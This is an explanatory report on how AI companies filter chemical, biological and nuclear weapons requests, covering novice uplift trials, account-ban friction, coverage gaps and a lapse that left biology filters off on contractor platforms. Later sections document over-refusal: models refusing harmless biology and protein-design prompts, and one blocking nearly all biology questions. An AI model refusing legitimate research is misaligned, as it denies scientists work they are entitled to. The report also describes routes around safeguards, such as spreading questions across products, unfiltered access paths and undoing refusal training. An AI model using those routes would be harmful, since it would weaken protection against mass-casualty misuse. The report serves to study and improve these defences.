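None of the reports describes anyone building a weapon from a chatbot's instructions, and no responsible tester would try. Esvelt came closest in 2023. He asked ChatGPT how to assemble a deadly pathogen and put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The demonstration showed that the advice on materials was sound. It left open whether a novice could have made the pathogen, because Esvelt is an expert who would have noticed a mistake, and he did not assemble the pieces.

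### Information that was already public

The companies' most common defence is that a search engine or a library would have provided the same facts. Several independent experts partly agree. James Milnes, a former CBRN specialist for NATO and the British Ministry of Defence, told LBC that most of the underlying knowledge had been available for years. He thinks the main obstacles are still intent, access to materials and practical skill. Pearl made a similar point about a case outside CBRN. Members of the militant group Boko Haram had reportedly used a chatbot's advice on modifying motorcycles for an attack, and he thought a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as well.

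This is a good argument about single facts, but a person who wants to make a weapon also has to find the right paragraphs among thousands, notice which ones are wrong, put the steps in order and work out what to do when one fails. A chatbot may be able to do much of this work in a few minutes, even if every fact it uses is public. Hall told LBC that AI is very good at collecting information and explaining it step by step.

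Lennie Phillips, who investigated chemical attacks in Syria for the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, saw this kind of help in Grok's answers. He told LBC that they demystified laboratory work for people who had assumed they would need special facilities. The answers also gathered information on the mistakes that lead to arrest, so he believed that Grok could increase the number of potential attackers and make them harder to catch. In Relman's test, the chatbot went further than a reference book could, because it answered questions that had not been asked.

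Sanderford objected to the conversations on different grounds, saying that producing plausible text is far from giving someone what they need to act. She is right that fluent writing proves little, and only a study of uplift could measure the difference a chatbot makes. But an answer that wouldn't work can still encourage someone to try. Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, warned that confident explanations can make an attack seem feasible much faster than they actually make it feasible. Most people misled in this way would presumably fail, but some might poison themselves or their neighbours while trying.

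## How much would an answer that gets through help someone?

The specialists who read the reported conversations, and the expert who thought a few generated infographics might help a novice, were estimating uplift by judgement. What a filter is worth depends on that estimate. If *n* people seriously try to build a weapon, the number of attacks that a perfect filter prevents is

*n* × (chance of success with the AI's answers − chance of success without them).

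An answer that gets through is almost no help if it is already public or if the person lacks the laboratory skill to use it. A wrong answer may even waste a month of an attacker's time.

With 100 such people and chances of 1.5% and 1% (both invented), the filter prevents half an attack on average.

### The case for friction

OpenAI doesn't expect its filters to stop every dangerous answer. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, it mainly considers a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. It assumes that this person's main obstacle is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn through practice and seldom write down. The novice would therefore need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". Each new question gives the company another chance to refuse, block the answer or ban the account, and OpenAI calls the intended effect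 "meaningful friction".

The 2025 ChatGPT agent card estimated that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, which would allow time for account review. OpenAI claimed that even if a harmful answer got past every filter, it could detect the misuse and respond before severe harm followed. That is plausible only if a lot of time passes between the answer and the attack.

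Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance each week of noticing and banning an attacker. The chance of keeping the account is 0.8³ ≈ 51% for three weeks and 0.8¹² ≈ 7% for 12 weeks. The 20% is made up, but bans work much better against a slow project than a quick one.

Some projects are quick, and somebody who wants to poison a relative may need only one correct answer. OpenAI based its estimate on how an attacker might acquire or modify a respiratory virus, whereas most of the questions in The Wall Street Journal's report were about poisons. The friction argument is strongest for the weapons that could kill the most people. Those weapons are the right priority, but the argument is little reassurance about simpler ones.

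An attacker can also spread the questions across several products. OpenAI tries to recognize banned users who return with a new account, but it can't see what the same person asks Gemini or an open-weight model on a home computer. Each company therefore sees only part of the pattern that might have alarmed a reviewer.

More capable models could shorten the project. Two virologists from SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for about ten hours and found that it handled multi-part requests better than earlier models. It could provide background, experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single interaction. If one long answer replaces ten short ones, the company has one chance to intervene instead of ten. A novice using a model that makes fewer mistakes would also have fewer failed experiments to ask about.

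Friction is still useful against people who give up easily, who probably include many of those who ask a chatbot about weapons. Its value against the rest depends on how much the answers would have helped them.

### Two quizzes with the safeguards on

Three recent studies compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet and other ordinary sources. OpenAI ran one on ChatGPT agent before its release. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that could be solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them on work in a real laboratory.

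| Study | Participants | Safeguards | What it measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first quiz | 86 | On | Average score | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| OpenAI, second quiz | 81 | On | Average score | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | On | Accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Filters off | Share who completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

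OpenAI's participants were contractors with backgrounds in science or technology, but not biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological hazards. Each person took one quiz with the agent and one without it, using only search engines and other resources. The quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit.

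On the first quiz, people with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on average. Going by OpenAI's published margins of error, the true difference could be from about −3 to +15 points. On the second quiz, they scored 0.9 points lower, with a range of about −13 to +11.

OpenAI tested only whether the agent had a large effect, which it defined as more than 0.6 standard deviations. Based on the spread of the scores, that is about 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. The *p*-values were 0.95 and 0.99, so OpenAI had no evidence of an effect that large. Testing in the opposite direction would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations. But a gain of ten points on the first quiz would fit the data, so the study does not show that the agent had no effect.

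Because the participants used the product with early versions of its safeguards, we can't tell from the result whether the model lacked the information to help or the safeguards stopped it from helping. Without AI, people with no training in biology earned about 40% of the points in an hour, so a lot of the material was evidently easy to find.

OpenAI also used this study to argue that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless answers collected over many sessions. The study is poor evidence for that, because it was a one-hour quiz and participants had no time to collect answers that way.

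### Problems at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave participants much more time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants could also compare several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

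On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Experts without AI, who had up to half an hour per question, scored 31.0%. Novices with AI also beat the experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, but not on a test of general molecular biology.

AI did not help with one long virology task, on which people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this left participants little to do but interpret it. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the result. Still, the result suggests that much of a chatbot's value to a novice comes from finding the right source, even when that source is public.

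The participants often could not tell when they were wrong. Those with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy. A person planning an attack has no answer key to check against, and finding out which parts of the advice are wrong could take months in a laboratory.

In their written responses, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use. That goes too far, because people may not have mentioned every refusal, and the companies may have allowed many of the questions. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. But the researchers rightly note that refusals are easy to recognize and may prompt a determined user to look elsewhere. Participants in this study always had another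 model available.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues came closest to measuring how much an unfiltered answer helps, because the AI models ran without safety classifiers and the participants had to do the experiments themselves. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

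In the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical help, and the virus was a harmless one often used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The difference could easily be due to chance, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

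AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

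The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The estimated range for the core tasks extended up to a 2.35-fold increase, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 16%. Most novices would still fail at that rate, although it would take only one success to cause a pandemic.

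The conditions made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials and divided the project into separate tasks, and participants had no reason to hide their work. But they could not study at home, ask a friend for help or continue after eight weeks, and they had much less motivation than someone set on killing people.

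One of the trial's senior authors discussed these limits in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post explains that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The author suggests running new trials about every six months.

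### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A common explanation for such results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which text conveys badly. The trial gives this some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. A video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

But the chatbots also made many mistakes. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but chose the right ones about as often, partly because the models frequently suggested the wrong ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. It reports that the models often gave incorrect advice and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

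This difference matters for predicting the effect of newer models. A better model can give better advice, but it doesn't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues show that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A newer model chose the right DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one got both wrong. If bad advice held the AI group back, repeating the trial with current models could show a much larger effect.

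Some biologists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Hong's trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. But only 5 of those 76 people completed all three core tasks, so learning one basic skill does not mean someone can finish a project.

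There is little other hands-on evidence. In a pilot study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, nonexperts used OpenAI's models while they learned to engineer bacteria that produce insulin. The lab reported that AI could improve novices' skills in several ways, but the study was too small to estimate the effect reliably.

### Higher scores on written tests

Scores on written biology tests have risen quickly. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, test-takers read about laboratory problems and choose which of several statements are true. They get credit only if the whole selection is correct. Human experts averaged about 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded on this test.

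That percentage leaves out the questions Astra refused. In OpenAI's own run, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with them counted as right. Leaving them out would give about 60%. How refusals are counted makes more difference on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% with them counted as right. The expert benchmark was 80%. When refusals counted as right, Astra passed the expert benchmark on three of OpenAI's four tests of practical biology. On the fourth, which asks open-ended questions about repairing published protocols, it scored 45.4% against a benchmark of 54%.

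These scores are a good reason for caution, but they don't measure uplift. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The AI group in the laboratory trial had access to o3 that summer, yet hardly anyone finished the core tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies might change its conclusion that Astra needs the safeguards for a High-capability model.

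A written test describes the problem to the model clearly, in an expert's words. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. An attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, practise until the techniques work and keep the project secret from suppliers, neighbours and the police. This takes time, and the money may run out or somebody may become suspicious before the work is finished. A chatbot can advise on some of these problems, but a test score doesn't show whether its advice would solve them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a review mainly about this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the real risk.

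### People who already have the skills

Most of this evidence concerns novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. For the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spend three to five hours with a version that would not refuse. They thought it would especially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors that could set a partly experienced person back months.

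Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that all five risky uses of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. OpenAI has a separate threshold, called Critical, for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra stayed below the indicative limits on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this purpose. But in these tests the model predicts things like how a change to a protein affects its function. No expert takes part, so the tests don't measure uplift either.

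METR's author wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, though these will be harder to run than the novice trial. Experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous. The results would also be directly relevant to OpenAI's friction argument. An expert can spot a wrong answer and fix many failures alone, so may need to ask only a few questions, leaving the company few chances to intervene.

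## Which hazards, products and users do the filters leave uncovered?

OpenAI and Anthropic ban help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the filter scores they publish are for biology. The companies did not add their strictest filters to all their products at the same time, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no filter at all.

### Four hazards in the policies, one in most of the tests

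When OpenAI released the first Sora in December 2024, it tracked four categories of risk: CBRN, persuasion, cybersecurity and model autonomy. In April 2025 it revised its framework for classifying dangerous models and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. Its 2026 system cards have a category for biology and chemistry but none for radiological or nuclear weapons. The usage policy still bans chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the models may well refuse to help with a nuclear weapon. But OpenAI publishes tests and thresholds for the categories it tracks, so outsiders can at least see some evidence on biology.

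OpenAI used tests of biological ability to classify GPT-5.5 Instant for both biological and chemical hazards. In the model's card, the company explains that it gives these tests priority because biological threats could be more severe. All four tests in the card are about biology, mostly about troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

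Anthropic also combines the two hazards. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, it ran five automated tests for the combined category, all on biology, and did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons. It monitors conversations for chemical risks but blocks only high-priority content about chemical weapons that is not dual-use. A question about a substance with ordinary industrial uses may therefore get an answer even if monitoring later detects it. Anthropic's researchers tested their improved 2025 classifier on chemical weapons alone, so the company knows how to build a broader filter.

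| Hazard | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Tracks the risk and publishes scores for its filters | Tracks the risk and blocks in real time |
| Chemical | Tracks it together with biology, using biology tests | Tracks it together with biology, blocks the clearest weapons content and monitors for the rest |
| Nuclear | Bans it but does not track it | Has run a classifier on part of Claude's traffic |
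| Radiological | Bans it but does not track it | Bans it; published no separate score with the nuclear classifier |

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a good case for focusing on biological weapons that could start a pandemic. He argues that a chemical attack, though terrible, is a much smaller threat. But risk depends on more than the size of the worst case. A poisoner may need only one answer, so immediate filtering matters more for chemistry than for a long biological project.

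### The nuclear classifier

A company can't easily judge by itself whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because the details that would make it dangerous are often secret. In April 2024, Anthropic began getting help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about weapons development from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

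Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

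The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all its mistakes were missed weapons prompts, these figures also show how many of the test prompts were about weapons:

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%.

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless nuclear conversations could make no mistakes on 80 of them (at 95% confidence). In real use, where nearly all questions about nuclear technology presumably come from students, patients and people following the news, a 4% error rate would produce far more false alarms than real cases. The test was therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

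In Anthropic's trial on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Another tool, which summarizes many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but red teamers write deliberately alarming prompts, and Anthropic did not publish how many of those prompts the classifier missed.

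Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. Monitoring can alert staff to a suspicious account, but it does not necessarily stop the model from answering. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. When it announced its part in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in research, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department. It may still use the classifier, but how much of Claude's traffic the classifier now covers is unclear.

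The published scores are for questions about nuclear weapons. Someone who wanted to scatter radioactive material would ask different questions, and the scores don't measure how well the classifier would recognize them.

### When the fast models got the strict filters

OpenAI first applied the High classification and the strict biology safeguards to ChatGPT's fast models when it released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026. The fast models had apparently gone without the classification for about nine months. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 Instant to refuse potentially harmful biology requests, added automated monitors that can interrupt a conversation, and applied its measures against accounts that misuse the model.

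The monitors were useful from the start. In OpenAI's tests with synthetic biology prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than earlier models by itself, but much better when combined with the monitors. Without them, the model would have had to rely on its refusals, which had become weaker.

The classification was at least partly a precaution. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than the expert benchmark of 36.4% and the other OpenAI models in the comparison on one test of repairing laboratory protocols, but it exceeded the median expert's score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions.

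OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant three months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August updates, subscribers to the more expensive plans got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August. Free users and those on the cheaper Go plan got a different default model, apparently GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI treated both models as High in biology and chemistry and gave them the safeguards introduced with GPT-5.6 in July. The default models for free and paying users now have the same classification, but their protection may differ because OpenAI adapted the July safeguards to what each model could do.

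Products with the same model name can also differ. After the August update, the programming app Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions of Sol and Luna, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations used the August versions. Each version can be set to put more or less effort into an answer, and OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest setting because most use happens there. A tester who finds a fault in "GPT-5.6 Sol" should therefore record the app, date and setting, or others may test a different product and conclude that the fault does not exist.

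Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, but Anthropic treats it as possibly able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make a known weapon, so it protects Sonnet 5 with real-time classifiers too. What such a filter catches can change after a release. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it to flag many fewer harmless requests while still catching harmful and dual-use research content.

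### What an app inherits from the model behind it

Many chatbots and homework helpers run on a model that another company built. The protection they inherit depends mainly on where that model runs.

If an app sends its users' messages to OpenAI or Anthropic through an API, the answers come from a model with the maker's refusal training, and the maker can run its filters on the messages. SecureBio found blocks in the API when it tested Claude and Grok, so at least some filters work there too. But the settings may differ from those in the maker's own app, and Anthropic exempts some approved customers from its classifiers. So an outsider cannot assume that a homework app built on Claude has the same filters as Anthropic's Claude app.

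Account review works less well through an API. Suppose 50,000 students use a homework app that has a single account with the model's maker. If one student asks about a nerve agent every day, the maker sees a few flagged messages among the traffic of a large customer. It can't easily tell whether they came from one persistent person or from 30 curious ones. Suspending the account would also cut off the other 49,999 students. OpenAI has tried to solve this by letting developers attach an identifier to each user's messages, as its GPT-5 system card describes. The maker can then recognize the persistent student without knowing who that is.

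If the developer instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the app gets only the refusals that the maker trained into the model. The developer can add a filter, such as the open-weight HaloGuard, and review users' accounts itself, but it may do neither, and users usually can't tell. A well-known model name in an app's advertising is therefore weak evidence that the app has good filters.

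### Eleven months without biology filters

Companies sometimes exempt their own staff and testers from the filters, and Anthropic accidentally extended such an exemption to outsiders. The company disclosed the mistake in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. It first released models with classifiers that block biological weapons content in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

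The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer. Multiplying the layers' miss rates does not account for a single setting that disables two layers at once.

Most of the contractors could talk freely with the models instead of only rating prepared answers. Anthropic had left their vetting to outside vendors, many of which had checks that could not have stopped even an attacker with a basic technical background. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red teamer.

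To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent through the platforms in those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red teaming explained all but 62 of the other 440. This is good evidence that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody exploited it at all, because Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous conversations and a patient attacker could have made each question look ordinary.

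In the risk report, Anthropic also raised one of its ratings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but Constantin attributes that change to misalignment, the risk that AI systems themselves act harmfully against their makers' intentions. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged the risk in August to be low but not negligible, according to Mowshowitz. It had already used almost the same words in its June card for Sonnet 5, after the filters were back on.

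Leaving that verdict at "low" is defensible if the review was sound, because few people want to build such a weapon and even fewer would have known about the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worried mainly that the lapse made other, similar mistakes more likely. He shares this worry and thinks people who claim to have defeated the classifiers may simply have found a way around them. In another example from the report, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the general public. In this case Anthropic could check the logs, and it considered the risk low.

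The lapse affected the feedback platforms, not the public Claude app, but it shows what the published scores leave out. The share of forbidden requests that a company actually catches is

recall of the filter × share of forbidden requests that reach the filter.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests it checks (its recall), but one forbidden request in ten arrives by a route where the filter is off. The company then catches only 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% of forbidden requests. A determined attacker would look for the unfiltered route, so the share caught could be much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic publish recall for some of their filters, but the share of forbidden requests that arrive unfiltered is harder to measure, because a company that knew about an unfiltered route would presumably close it.

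### Models that anyone can download

People can run an open-weight model without any filter, and the maker cannot fix faults in copies already downloaded. Users may also be able to undo the model's refusal training. The one safeguard the maker can still build in before release is to remove hazardous documents from the training data, to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. To filter the training data, they used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The resulting models knew much less about these subjects than a model trained on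 the unfiltered data, and they did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

But the filtered models could still read and explain dangerous information they had not learned when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation, because the studies of novices suggest that much of a chatbot's help to them is in finding the right source. Removing the knowledge from a model probably helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

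Anthropic tried something similar that month with material on all four CBRN hazards and reported that it had reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. The percentage needs some explanation. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, the model's score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The filtering therefore removed a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

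The model had little relevant knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on a model that has a lot of it. Anthropic found no significant loss in useful abilities such as mathematics and programming.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford in January 2026, found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will work out the missing facts from the material that remains. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of very different sizes. The largest would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same medical ability with filtered data as with unfiltered data. Removing individual tokens also did less damage to neighbouring subjects than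 removing whole documents. However, the largest of these models were still far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Medicine may also be easier to separate from other subjects than weapons are, because much of what a poisoner needs is ordinary chemistry, which a useful model has to know.

OpenAI filtered some CBRN material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to see what an attacker might achieve. This version still did worse than o3, and OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the High threshold. The result applies to gpt-oss and the training methods available that summer. If better methods appear, OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

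Removing knowledge from the training data also withholds it from everyone, including vetted vaccine researchers, for whom a company could have switched off a filter. The company could train a second model on the full data and keep it on its own servers, where filters and account review still work. For the public version, it has to decide before training how much biology its honest users can do without.

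## What happens to people who are flagged, rightly or wrongly?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can choose whom to answer, but a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send it the same words. A question about a failed culture, for example, seldom makes clear what the culture is for. Most of the people a filter flags are innocent, as the earlier base-rate example showed, and the harm to them depends on what the company does next. A blocked answer may waste an afternoon, but a suspended account could delay a project and a report to the police could end a career.

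### Scientists who get no answer

In 2025, red teamers testing ChatGPT agent flagged 25 cases of unnecessary caution. This is probably an undercount, because the testers were looking for dangerous answers. OpenAI thought its policy was more likely to block harmless questions than to let dangerous content through.

Marshall and colleagues later ran their 144 harmless biology prompts on 52 models, and most of the models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, refusing about 34 and 31 prompts respectively. The refusals clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. A virology student might therefore run into such a filter every week, even if a plant ecology student would hardly notice it.

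Stricter safeguards don't always affect harmless prompts this much. After Google tightened the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, the model refused far more of the hazardous prompts, but its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design, which researchers use to develop medicines. Each of its 47 sets contained three prompts with the same task but different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Across all the prompts, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, depending on the model. For the harmless human proteins alone, the rates were 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for Grok 4.20, according to the test's leaderboard, which Applied Scientific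 Intelligence runs.

To measure how well a model tells the targets apart, the researchers subtracted the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of the riskiest prompts it refused. For Grok 4.20 this gives

0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79,

the best result of all the models, although six others refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching the risky prompts, so its extra refusals apparently bought no safety on this test. A high score is not proof of good judgement, however. Even the riskiest of these prompts described plausible research, and refusing a scientist who is developing an antidote is also a mistake.

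Users may not gain much by explaining themselves to Claude. Almost all of its refusals cited safety policy in the same standard way, so Weidener and colleagues attributed them to Anthropic's filters rather than to the model's reasoning about each request. When they varied the standing instructions describing the assistant's role, the refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points.

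A refusal also does more damage when a model is running a long research task on its own, since one refused step can stop all the later ones. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, had 14 experts write 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the 16 set-ups tested refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The accompanying paper, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), attributes this to safeguards that react to the wording of a request instead of the biology behind it. xAI reported that its Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both refusing the hazardous tasks and completing the routine ones.

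In the most drastic case of over-blocking, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Users who asked one got an answer from a less capable Claude model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic said it had known the block would frustrate biologists, but that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

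The August update cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on the toxic parts of a snake's venom.

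Not every biologist objects to such blocks. In Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called them frustrating but right.

### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

Trusted access depends on who is sending a request, rather than on its wording. OpenAI offers it for its ordinary models through a form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to represent their organisation, and the research has to fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, checks on staff who might abuse their access, and a named person to watch for abuse. Approved uses include vaccine development, clinical work and supervised teaching.

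For more advanced work, OpenAI has a separate family of models called GPT-Rosalind. It launched the first one in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the model's safeguards differ from those of ChatGPT, which is open to almost anyone and filters its answers. OpenAI gives few customers access to GPT-Rosalind. It trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it doesn't run the monitors that block answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards, partly by checking whether the work still matches the purpose it approved.

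Customers also get a model that is better at laboratory work. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of predicting and troubleshooting real experiments, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI chose not to train it specifically on virology, which limits the harm a dishonest customer could do, and it did worse than GPT-5.5 at troubleshooting in that subject.

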